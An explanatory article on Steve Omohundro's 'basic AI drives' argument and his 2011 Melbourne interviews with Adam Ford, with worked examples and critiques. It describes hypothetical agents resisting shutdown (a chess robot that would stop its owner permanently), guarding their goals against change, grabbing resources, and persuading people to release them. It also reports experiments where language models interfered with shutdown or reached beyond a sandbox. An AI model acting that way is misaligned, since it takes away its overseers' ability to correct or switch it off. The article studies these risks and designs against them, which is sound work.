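# Adam Ford's interviews with Steve Omohundro on basic AI drives and safe AI

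## What Ford and Omohundro recorded, and the theory of rational agents behind it

Steve Omohundro is an American computer scientist. His paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) made an early case that a machine with almost any goal would resist shutdown, gather resources and improve itself, even if nobody programmed it to. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that a goal-seeking system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. In July and August 2011 Adam Ford, an Australian conference organiser and interviewer, recorded four conversations with him, one over Skype and three in Melbourne.

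By then Omohundro had made his argument about the danger and was working out what to build instead. Both the argument and the plan rest on a theory of rational choice that he took from economics. Much of what one might dispute in his later claims is already in that theory.

### The two men

Omohundro came to artificial intelligence from physics. According to Edge, the online science magazine, he took degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, then became a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. He designed the programming languages StarLisp and Sather, wrote the 3D graphics for Mathematica, and built systems that learned to read lips and control robots. He also founded Self-Aware Systems, a think tank on the effects of intelligent technology. He signed *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, the abstract of a talk for the Melbourne trip,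 as president of Omai Systems, a startup that planned to license AI technology to other companies. He later worked at Meta and Beneficial AI Research, according to London Futurists' 2024 *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro*. In 2024 he received the Future of Life Award, along with the design researcher Batya Friedman, who appeared with him on StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*.

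Ford is a data architect, analyst and engineer, according to his speaker's biography at Skepticon, an Australian sceptics' convention. He has co-organised conferences in Australia, the United States and China, and he convenes Future Day, a campaign for a regular day of thinking about the future. He also interviews futurists. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Ford interviewed on film in Oxford, noted in Overcoming Bias' *Adam Ford Interview* that Ford's YouTube channel held 506 videos, almost all of them with people who talk about the future. IEET (2014), the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, introduced him as Adam Ford "of The Rational Future", an earlier name for Science, Technology & the Future, a Melbourne group with a video channel and more than 150 past events.

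In 2011 Ford coordinated the Singularity Summit Australia and signed the announcement that Josling (2011) forwarded to a mailing list that June, in *Last day for early bird tickets for SIngularity Summit Australia*. The organisers used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines outthink people and forecasts stop working. According to ISPR's *Call* (2011), the Summit ran on 20 and 21 August at RMIT University, and its speakers also included the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Omohundro had told an interviewer that July that he was not a proponent of the singularity, because the term presupposes how the future will unfold and he would rather it unfolded slowly.

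### The recordings

Omohundro posted the four videos on his site that October (*Adam Ford Interviews*, 2011). He thanked Ford for organising the visit and Kevin Korb, who spoke on Bayesian AI at the same Summit, for hosting him. His list follows.

| Date in 2011 | Setting | Subject, as Omohundro lists it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Skype | none given |
| 23 August | the Observatory, Royal Botanic Gardens | none given |
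| 23 August | the Ornamental Lake, Royal Botanic Gardens | compassionate intelligence and AI |
| 24 August | a Faraday cage at Melbourne University | the basic AI drives, compassionate intelligence, "Sputnik moments" |

(A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that keeps out radio waves. A Sputnik moment is a shock that jolts a country into a technological race.)

Two of the conversations have a known subject, and the other two have only a date and a setting. Omohundro posted no transcripts, and no other written version or later conversation between the two men has come to light. A label is not enough evidence to attribute particular statements to him. His talks and slides from the same years do set out the argument, probably in much more detail than a lakeside conversation would.

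During the visit, Ford also filmed and edited Omohundro's talk at Monash University, for which an abstract and slides survive, and a panel after the Australian premiere of *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Advance publicity named two AI researchers for the question session, Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis; Self-Aware Systems lists Omohundro as a third. Omohundro also joined Krauss and Goertzel on a panel at the Summit. *Melbourne Discussion on the Perils of Prediction* (Omohundro, 2012) credits Sue Kim with the filming and Ford with the editing. The written records of both panels give only the topic and the speakers' names.

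### What a rational agent is

A month after the visit, Omohundro posted a definition of intelligence: "The ability to solve problems using limited resources." He knew of many alternatives. The leading textbook considers eight, and the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy. The important word in his version is "limited", because a program with unlimited computation could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, which would teach us little about intelligence.

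This definition covers a program that proves theorems but has no goals. The argument about drives needs a stronger definition, which Omohundro (2009) gives in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applies to any goal, and to systems built from either neural networks or theorem provers. The difference between the two definitions matters because the drives follow only from pursuing goals in the world, and evidence that a machine solves hard problems is not yet evidence that it pursues such goals.

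Goals in words run out quickly. Suppose a robot should play chess and also checkers, and cannot do both this afternoon. To decide, it needs to know how much each is worth, and economists express this with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent. Say that a game of chess scores 3, a game of checkers 1, and no game 0. Most actions have uncertain results, so the robot also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

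EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

If a trip to the chess club gives the robot an even chance of finding an opponent, the trip's expected utility is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0, or 1.5. A guaranteed game of checkers at home is worth 1, so the robot goes to the club. If the chance were one in four, the trip would be worth only 0.75 and the robot would stay home. A rational agent, in the sense Omohundro uses throughout, always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so an agent with a dreadful goal can still be perfectly rational.

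Real agents act many times and learn as they go. Omohundro (2011), in *Minds Making Minds*, the slides for his Summit talk, extended the rule to a whole life of N steps. At each step *t* the agent receives a sensation Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. Its utility function scores complete sequences of sensations, and its prior probability P encodes what it expects to sense if it acts in a given way. The rational action is then

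Aₜ = argmax Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ)

where *n* is the last step, the sum runs over everything the agent might still sense, "argmax" means "the action that makes this largest", and the agent assumes that it will go on choosing rationally afterwards. Omohundro labelled this "The Formula for Intelligence!" It does contain a lot. Learning from experience is in there, because past sensations change the probabilities of future ones, and so is planning, because today's action counts for what it makes possible later.

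### Why a machine would come to fit the formula

Nobody builds AI by typing in that formula, but Omohundro expects machines to end up near it because the alternatives waste resources. His example, which included the city he was speaking in, is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Memphis, it will drive to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, provided each preference is strong enough to be worth the cost of the drive. If each leg costs $100 in fuel, the agent ends up where it began with $300 less, and it has the same reason to set off again. No utility function can describe its preferences, because Memphis would need a higher utility than itself.

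An adversary can do this to the agent on purpose by charging it a fee for each swap. Economists describe a similar way to exploit inconsistent beliefs, which Omohundro called "dutch bets", a set of wagers that the victim willingly accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. He then turned to the expected utility theorem, which he called remarkable. By his account, others can exploit any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility, under some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates correctly on evidence.

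That is stronger than what the theorem proves. The result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s starts from axioms about an agent's preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
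- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the agent acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Later economists extended the result to agents that supply their own probabilities. The claim that anyone who breaks an axiom will lose money is separate, and the example of Memphis, New York and Chicago supports it only for transitivity.

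The argument looks weakest in its assumption of completeness. Suppose an agent cannot rank a job in Memphis against a very different job in New York, even when the Memphis job comes with a $100 bonus. It might trade Memphis with the bonus for New York, then New York for Memphis without the bonus, and lose $100. But it can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then keeps its money and still has no single utility function that captures its preferences. So the argument does not show that every capable agent must maximize expected utility, though a capable agent will probably avoid losses it can foresee, and expected utility is a reasonable first guess at how it behaves.

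Omohundro had another reason for expecting AI to become fully rational. Irrationality is also a disadvantage in markets and natural selection, he noted, but only where some competitor is already exploiting it. A self-improving system, one that can change its own software or hardware to reach its goals better, could look for every weakness in itself that anyone might ever exploit and repair those it could fix without using too many resources. In a 2007 talk, whose transcript Self-Aware Systems (2007) posted, he argued that this process makes all systems converge on a small class of rational economic agents, whatever their starting design.

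To repair a circular preference, the agent has to drop one of the three preferences in the circle. That changes its goals, which Omohundro elsewhere expects such systems to resist. The agent would presumably accept some repair, because driving in circles is bad by all its own standards. But the argument doesn't determine which preference it would drop, so a designer who knew the original, inconsistent system could not infer what the repaired one would prefer.

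### Minds that cannot afford to be rational

Omohundro calculates that computing the formula directly takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ computational steps, where S and A now stand for the number of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each and a life of only twenty time steps, that is about 2 × 10⁴¹. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about six million billion years. No physical agent is fully rational, so a theory that covered only fully rational agents would not apply to any physical agent.

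Omohundro's answer was the rationally-shaped mind, which was also the subject of the Monash talk that Ford filmed. He argued that real systems have to be irrational, "but not arbitrarily irrational", because something shaped them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to make a profit, and AI researchers shape software. This lets him set aside odd cases, such as an agent whose goal is to change its goal or to be wrong about the world.

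In the model, the shaped mind is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each new sensation moves it from its current state to another by a fixed rule, and each state has a fixed action. The shaper is a fully rational agent that considers a class of such machines that fit within given limits on memory and time, and picks the one whose behaviour gives the shaper the highest expected utility. The maximising happens only once, when the shaper chooses the design, and the machine then follows its fixed rules.

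The best design depends on the budget and the world. In Omohundro's simplest case, food lies to the left and electric shocks to the right, so the best machine always moves left and needs no senses. If the food is in the middle of a grid with shocks around the edge, the machine has to sense which side of the centre it is on and step back towards it, but it still needs no memory. Learning becomes useful when there is something the shaper does not know. Faced with two levers that pay out at unknown rates, the best machine tries both for a while, estimates the rates, and then sticks with the lever that has the higher estimate. Larger budgets allow memory of particular episodes, reasoning from models of the world, reasoning about one's own reasoning, and eventually self-improvement. The largest allow a fully rational agent, which has no need to improve itself.

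This improves on the 2008 talk by explaining why a bacterium with a few thousand genes can be well designed without being clever, and what "as rational as possible" means for a machine with given resources. The model's weakness is its assumption that the shaper surveys a class of designs and picks the best. Evolution, companies and research teams tinker with what they have and stop when it works. The model therefore describes what an ideal designer would build, and how closely a real product resembles it depends on how good the real designer was.

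Omohundro's claims became more modest to match. The 2011 slides replace the convergence he had asserted for all systems in 2007 with the conjecture that self-improving minds approach a good approximation of the best mind their computing resources allow. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) includes the qualification in its title and starts from the designer's perspective, with the engineers of a missile defence system, who have strong reason to optimise it because mistakes are deadly. According to the Monash abstract, the drives carry over from fully rational minds to rationally-shaped ones "in many regimes", but not necessarily all.

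## Why a goal-seeking system would protect itself, gather resources and improve itself

Omohundro argued for the drives using the example of a chess-playing robot. At the March 2008 conference in Memphis, another speaker had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the same audience that a chess robot could do harm too. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other computers and steal resources.

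In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the chess robot a utility function that rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot therefore has no fear of death and no greed. Any goals it has apart from chess are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach another goal.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 500 games a year for 10 years and cares only about its total wins.

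### Improving itself

A change to the robot's software affects every game it plays afterwards, so a system that can improve itself has reason to do it early. Suppose the robot loses playing time worth 50 wins while it rewrites its search program, and then wins 20 more games a year. At the start of year one, with ten years left to play, the rewrite would add 200 wins. With two years left it would add only 40, and the robot would do better to leave the program alone.

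For the same reason, a mistaken rewrite that subtly altered the robot's goals would spoil its whole future by its present standards, so it has reason to study its own design before changing it. It also has reason to clarify its goals. Its designers may have left them implicit in an algorithm, and later versions of the robot will make changes of their own. For those changes to serve its present goals, the robot needs to state them exactly. The abstract of Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) follows this order, from self-modelling and self-improvement to an explicit utility function.

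Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid a system from improving itself. A capable system would treat any barrier to a useful change as a problem to solve, and if its designers gave it a revulsion to altering its own code, it might build another agent to do the work. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. But *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his paper, points out that many people reject high-powered careers and have no wish to improve themselves in his sense. These people should count as evidence against the drive if those who do want to improve themselves count as evidence for it. This objection weakens the analogy more than the calculation, because people who pass up a promotion usually have other things they want to do, whereas the chess robot has no other goals.

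### Keeping its goals, and an honest score

Now someone proposes that from year two the robot should also play checkers, which would halve its chess wins. Its expected total would fall from 5,000 to 500 + 9 × 250, or 2,750, so it resists. It might be content with checkers after the change, but in the standard argument, as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains it, an agent still considering a new goal judges the options by its current one.

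Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a machine has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world:

- The utility function might refer to itself. If an agent values the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, its best move is to rewrite the function.
- Storage might be scarce, so that the agent gains by deleting parts of the function it never expects to use.
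- In a conflict, an agent might give itself a taste for costly revenge and let its opponents see it, as a deterrent. Omohundro credited this one to Carl Shulman and found it the most interesting.

By 2013 Omohundro had added that a system might agree to change its goals under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of the old ones. The chess robot would also agree to switch to checkers if the alternative were a shutdown after year one, because agreeing gives it 2,750 wins and refusing gives it 500. Such bargains may be common. The 2020 paper argues that AI systems in a highly competitive world might converge on nearly the same utility function, the one that works best on everybody else. The drive to preserve goals would then hold mainly for systems strong enough not to need anyone's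 consent.

A chess robot can also go wrong by inflating its own score. If its utility function is to maximise the register that counts its wins, it can increase the number directly without playing. Omohundro compared this to rats with wires in their pleasure centres, which pressed a button all day and refused food. His remedy was to define utility by what should happen in the world. A robot whose goal is to win real games has reason to protect its register from corruption, because a false count would mislead it about how it was doing. This is a sound answer to the problem as he posed it, but it assumes that designers can write down what they want in the world, when often they can only reward what they can measure.

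### The off switch

Roboticists who get nervous questions about safety like to answer that they can always unplug the machine. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro asks what that means for the robot's expected utility. Suppose its owner plans to switch it off after year one. If it complies, it wins 500 games. Say that resisting costs it 100 wins' worth of effort and works with probability 0.9, and that if resistance fails the shutdown goes ahead as planned. Then resisting is worth

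0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 500 − 100 = 4,450

which is almost nine times as much. The robot does not need good odds, either. At the same cost, resistance pays whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 45. If the owner keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop the owner permanently, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

The result depends heavily on what the utility function counts. If only games in year one count, compliance is worth 500 and resistance 400, and the robot lets the owner switch it off. If wins by any robot count and an equally good replacement is ready, compliance is worth the full 5,000. Omohundro considered copies and still expected a system to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

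Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a line about chess and off switches that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. He was baffled that very smart people still resisted it. One reason may be that they had ordinary chess programs in mind. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that such a program's goals have meaning only within its search space. This is true of chess programs, which search through board positions that don't include their own power cables. The calculation applies only to a machine that represents itself as a thing in the world, with an off switch that it could do something about. Omohundro expected sufficiently powerful systems to become like that through learning and self-improvement, but the calculation does not show that they will.

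### Getting resources and using them well

More computing power would improve the robot's play, and more money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro listed space, time, free energy and matter as basic resources that help with almost any goal. Getting them early is better because the system can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. He inferred a drive to explore, eventually into space, where most resources are. A system could get what others own through trade, manipulation, theft or violence, and could also develop better solar and fusion power.

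The system would also use its resources carefully, shifting them between its parts until a little more would add the same expected utility in any part. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle. If one more processor would add three wins in the search program but only one in the opening library, the search program should keep getting processors until the two gains are equal.

### The resource argument as mathematics

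Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument about resources into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks the best strategy that its resources allow.

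Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live. Whether it leaves that region alone depends on whether it can find what the paper calls a cheap lunch there, a plan that may tie up some resources for a while but uses none of them up and yields new ones. (Solar panels come close, since they take energy to make and later return it.) Let *u* be the value of the best result the agent can get elsewhere without outside resources. If a cheap lunch in the region would provide the resources for a result elsewhere worth more than *u*, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that the region's state can change its utility by at most Δ*u*, it still extracts resources whenever the result elsewhere would be worth more than *u* + Δ*u*.

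Their toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently ruins that bit, or spend a unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If a region has no weight and the other regions contain enough 0s to flip, the agent burns all the bits in the unweighted region, or all but one. If the region does have weight, the agent turns nearly all its bits into 1s or burns them. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked its old pattern would be worse off.

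Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. The proofs matter less than the assumptions behind them. The model assumes that the agent values only the final state, not how it got there, and that it finds the best strategy however hard that is to compute. Because the agent is also assumed to stand outside the universe it acts on, the model can represent its death only crudely, through special rules that take away its actions. The theorems therefore give decent support to Omohundro's claim that such a system would gather resources, but much less to his claim that it would protect itself.

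### Would it pay to cooperate?

Waser's *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, a state that intelligent agents tend to move towards. Cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals, so by Omohundro's own reasoning an intelligent machine should seek them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while trade is the machine's most efficient way to get what people have. That is plausible for a machine no stronger than the people it trades with. But under their model, a machine that could gain far more by force, and that nobody could stop, would use force. Waser's argument therefore applies while machines are weak, which is when people need it least. Waser later seems to have wanted more than an attractor. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, he warned that a machine self without a good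 blueprint could threaten humanity's existence, and considered giving machine selves moral emotions that they could not modify.

### Goals drawn at random

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave Omohundro's claim about "almost any goal" a more careful form, which he called instrumental convergence. It holds that the same few instrumental goals are worth pursuing for a wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested this by drawing an agent's desires at random. Each way the world could turn out is independently assigned a random value, with the same average for all. Gallow then asked which choices we should expect from a perfectly rational agent with those desires.

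For any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, some biases appear, including one towards options that leave less to chance. The utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw. If an act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of four draws, which has half the spread. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

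Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between *a* and *b*, and a change of desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two random draws. If it changes them, it gets a single draw. When all three draws come from the same distribution, the agent does better by keeping its desires two times out of three. The same mechanism favours choices that leave more choices open later, which can work against survival. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The random agent leans towards roulette because it leads to more possible choices. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, gathering resources or self-improvement.

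He adds that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most sensibly don't spend their lives trying to get it.

The weak point is that Gallow draws the desire for each world independently. An agent with a real goal values similar worlds similarly. The chess robot values a world with 4,000 wins almost exactly as much as one with 4,001, and both far above one with 500, whereas Gallow's agent could love the first, hate the second and be indifferent to the third. Resources are useful because they move an agent towards a whole class of outcomes that it likes, and independent draws rule out such classes from the start. *Instrumental Divergence* is therefore a stronger objection to the phrase "almost any goal" than to the chess robot example.

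*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a narrower claim that survives Gallow's argument: if a goal needs a period of continued operation, an early shutdown by definition reduces how fully it is achieved. This doesn't depend on any bias across random goals, but it also doesn't show that resisting shutdown is worthwhile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals, and what serves one may not serve the whole set. If the chess robot also cared enough about its owner's wishes to count defiance as a loss of 4,000 wins, resisting would be worth 450 wins, less than complying, so it would comply. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that people also value keeping their options open, and that an agent could do so without wanting those options badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

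### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Goal preservation did better in Gallow's test than anything else on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue against it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping the goal is never a failure to take a required means to a goal it has.

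In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she paints as she should. On the second she doesn't paint, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. The example raises the question of when she was irrational.

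The critic answers that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided to leave the button alone. She still wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure happens, because it never fails at the goal while it has it. But according to the critic, Marian's fault is that she neglected a necessary means to her goal while she still had that goal.

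The critic is right about Omohundro's rational agent. Omohundro's 2011 formula scores the agent's whole life with one utility function, so the agent gives a lower score today to a future in which it loses its goal. Another commenter put the difference in symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t* and *V*ₜ the agent's values at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) judges the future by its present values, so it protects them. If it instead maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), it judges each moment by the values it will have then, and would like to switch at once to goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The timing problem therefore doesn't change the conclusion about the chess robot. It does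 show that goal preservation depends on the agent judging the future by its present values, and designers might build an agent that doesn't.

### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments on language models now bear on self-protection. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems on a test computer. Partway through, a notice warned them that the computer would shut down before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), which covered more models and more prompt wordings, reported rates of up to 97%, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

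Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions to finish the problems and a notice about a shutdown, and may have guessed wrong about which took priority. When the two researchers stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped in the models they tested. Palisade's later runs suggest that ambiguity doesn't fully explain the interference, since some models still interfered under clearer instructions. But the rates varied greatly with the wording of the instruction and even its position in the prompt.

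These runs don't settle whether the model has a drive in Omohundro's sense. Such a drive doesn't require a wish to live. A model that interferes with a shutdown because its maths problems would be left unfinished is doing what the chess robot does. But a model might instead have learned in training to push past anything that interrupts a task, without weighing outcomes, and it would look the same in these runs. A better test would vary how much the model loses by stopping and check whether its resistance changes too, since the chess robot would resist strongly if nine more years of play were at stake but not at all for one more game.

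Anthropic's figures from November 2026 relate more closely to the drive for resources. Its testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), reported 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The test measured whether models reached beyond their limits, not whether they were gathering resources for later use, as Omohundro's robot would. The fall is compatible with his theory, since something in the newer model may counteract the drive, but a rise would have been compatible too. The newer model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside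 tests harder to predict.

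## Omohundro's plan in 2011: limited systems first, with humane values built in

Omohundro thought that a chess robot with no other values would behave like a human sociopath fixated on chess. He proposed giving such machines further values and building weak machines before strong ones. He explained both ideas in *The Future of Computing: Meaning and Values*, an article for the Australian magazine *Issues* that Self-Aware Systems posted in January 2012, five months after his trip to Melbourne.

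### The robot and the cash machine

The robot could get around each rule if its designers took the obvious approach of forbidding bad acts as they thought of them. Suppose it wants money for chess and robs people leaving cash machines. If its designers give it a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, it robs people just beyond that distance. If they give it the value that stealing money is wrong, it steals something else or gets the money in a way that doesn't count as stealing. If they forbid it to take things by force, it hires somebody to do that.

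Each of these patches blocks one way of getting money, but money remains just as useful for chess. The robot then looks for the next best way, and if it is cleverer than its designers, it will probably find one they missed. Omohundro concluded that it is much easier to describe what a system should do than to anticipate everything it shouldn't. He wanted the robot to care about how its actions affect other people. A robot that counts the victim's loss against its own gain has less reason to look for loopholes, because the victim loses the money however the robot gets it.

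The designers have to do this at the beginning, since a rational system resists later changes to its goals. Omohundro (2011) listed that resistance as a theorem in his conference slides, *Design principles for safe AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of a human mind. The theorem's assumptions include a mind that stands outside the world it acts on. If he was right, the designers get only one attempt at setting the values, and they make it when they know least about the system.

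### Building in stages

There would be only one attempt to answer a question that philosophers have failed to settle in thousands of years. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, a paper that Self-Aware Systems posted in March 2012, Omohundro considered the utilitarian proposal to maximise the sum of everyone's utility. The philosopher Derek Parfit had shown that, under this proposal, a hugely overpopulated world in which everyone barely survives is better than a smaller one full of very happy people. A powerful machine with that utility function might try to create the overpopulated world.

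Safe-AI Scaffolding was meant to buy time for such questions. The name comes from ancient builders, who propped up stone structures that were unstable until complete and then took the props away. The first AI systems would have values chosen to counteract the drives, and Omohundro gave three examples:

- To counteract the drive for resources, the system puts a low value on using anything outside a fixed pool that its designers specify at the start.
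- To counteract self-protection, it puts a high value on shutting itself down gracefully in specified circumstances.
- To prevent uncontrolled self-modification, it values getting human approval for any change to itself.

These values also have loopholes. A system confined to a fixed pool of resources could start a program elsewhere that uses more, so Omohundro's 2011 slides also require any computation the system sets off to obey the same limits. That rule doesn't cover a system that persuades a person to help it. Human approval has the same weakness, as Omohundro knew. In a July 2011 interview, he described an experiment in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a simulation and tried to persuade people to release him. Several did, although it cost them fairly large sums of real money.

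Omohundro planned to prove mathematically that his systems would stay within their limits, but he did not want to rely on constraints alone. A system that wants something beyond its limits has a reason to look for gaps in them, such as places where the real hardware differs from the designers' model of it. He preferred a system that wants to obey. Such a system may still not be clever enough to work out which action counts as obeying, so he proposed a hybrid that searches freely for good plans but also has some built-in actions that its designers have proved safe. The standard built-in action is to turn itself off if anything is not as expected.

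The slides then give the order of work:

1. People build System 1, a limited system with proven safety properties that runs on ordinary hardware.
2. System 1 helps to design human utility functions, a social contract for AI systems, and a "global immune system" against dangerous technology.
3. System 1 also designs better hardware, about which it is easier to prove things, and System 2, which has fewer restrictions but stronger guarantees.
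4. System 2 improves these designs and goes on to design System 3, and so on.

Omohundro admitted that limiting a system for safety would make it less powerful than a freer one, because a system with fixed amounts of energy, hardware and time can't respond creatively to the unexpected. He still expected limited systems to be far more powerful than the software of 2011, and so strong enough for the work in steps 2 and 3. The plan depends on this assumption. System 1 has to be weak enough for people to check and strong enough to help with problems that people can't solve alone, and he gave no argument that one machine can be both.

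### How much should a shutdown be worth?

The plan avoids the resistance to new goals because each generation starts with fresh values, so nobody has to change those of a working system. But this only helps if the old generation lets people switch it off. The plan therefore depends heavily on that generation placing a high value on shutting down, as Omohundro wanted, though he didn't say how high.

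The chess robot's switch-off calculation gives some idea of the difficulty. Keep the same invented numbers: 500 wins a year for ten years, and resistance that costs 100 wins and works nine times in ten. Let *R* be the number of wins still to come, and let *B* be a fixed bonus, measured in wins, that the robot gets for complying and loses if it resists. Resisting is worth 0.9*R* − 100, so the robot complies if *B* is larger than that. If *B* is larger than *R*, however, the robot does better switched off than playing, and it gains by frightening its owner into reaching for the switch (assuming that this costs it nothing). A safe bonus therefore has to satisfy

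0.9*R* − 100 < *B* < *R*

| Shutdown after | Wins still to come (*R*) | Robot complies if *B* is above | Robot provokes shutdown if *B* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 1 | 4,500 | 3,950 | 4,500 |
| year 2 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| year 3 | 3,500 | 3,050 | 3,500 |
| year 5 | 2,500 | 2,150 | 2,500 |

No fixed bonus works throughout. A bonus of 3,975 is correct after years one and two, but after year three the robot would gain 475 by misbehaving until somebody switched it off.

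A time limit works better. Omohundro also suggested values that let a system run only for a set period. If games after that period have no value to the robot, *R* is zero when the period ends, so the robot has no reason to resist being switched off and needs no bonus. This works for a planned retirement, but it doesn't help an owner who notices halfway through that something is wrong, which is when an off switch matters most.

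Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues took up the general problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and carries over to any subsystem it builds. The philosopher Thornley's statement of the problem includes the condition that the agent otherwise pursue its goals competently, without which a machine that did nothing would meet the requirements.

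Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a way to set the bonus in 2010. His idea, utility indifference, is to let the bonus change so that it always equals what the agent gives up. Call the agent's ordinary utility function *U*ₓ and the one it should follow after the button press *U*ᵧ. In the version that LessWrong's *Utility indifference* describes, the agent receives an offset θ on top of *U*ᵧ once someone presses the button:

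θ = max E[*U*ₓ] − max E[*U*ᵧ]

where each term is the highest expected utility the agent could get under that function. After year one the chess robot's best prospect is 4,500 wins. If a tidy shutdown scores 1, the offset is 4,499, and the robot gets 4,500 either way. Resisting would now only waste effort, and provoking a shutdown would gain it nothing.

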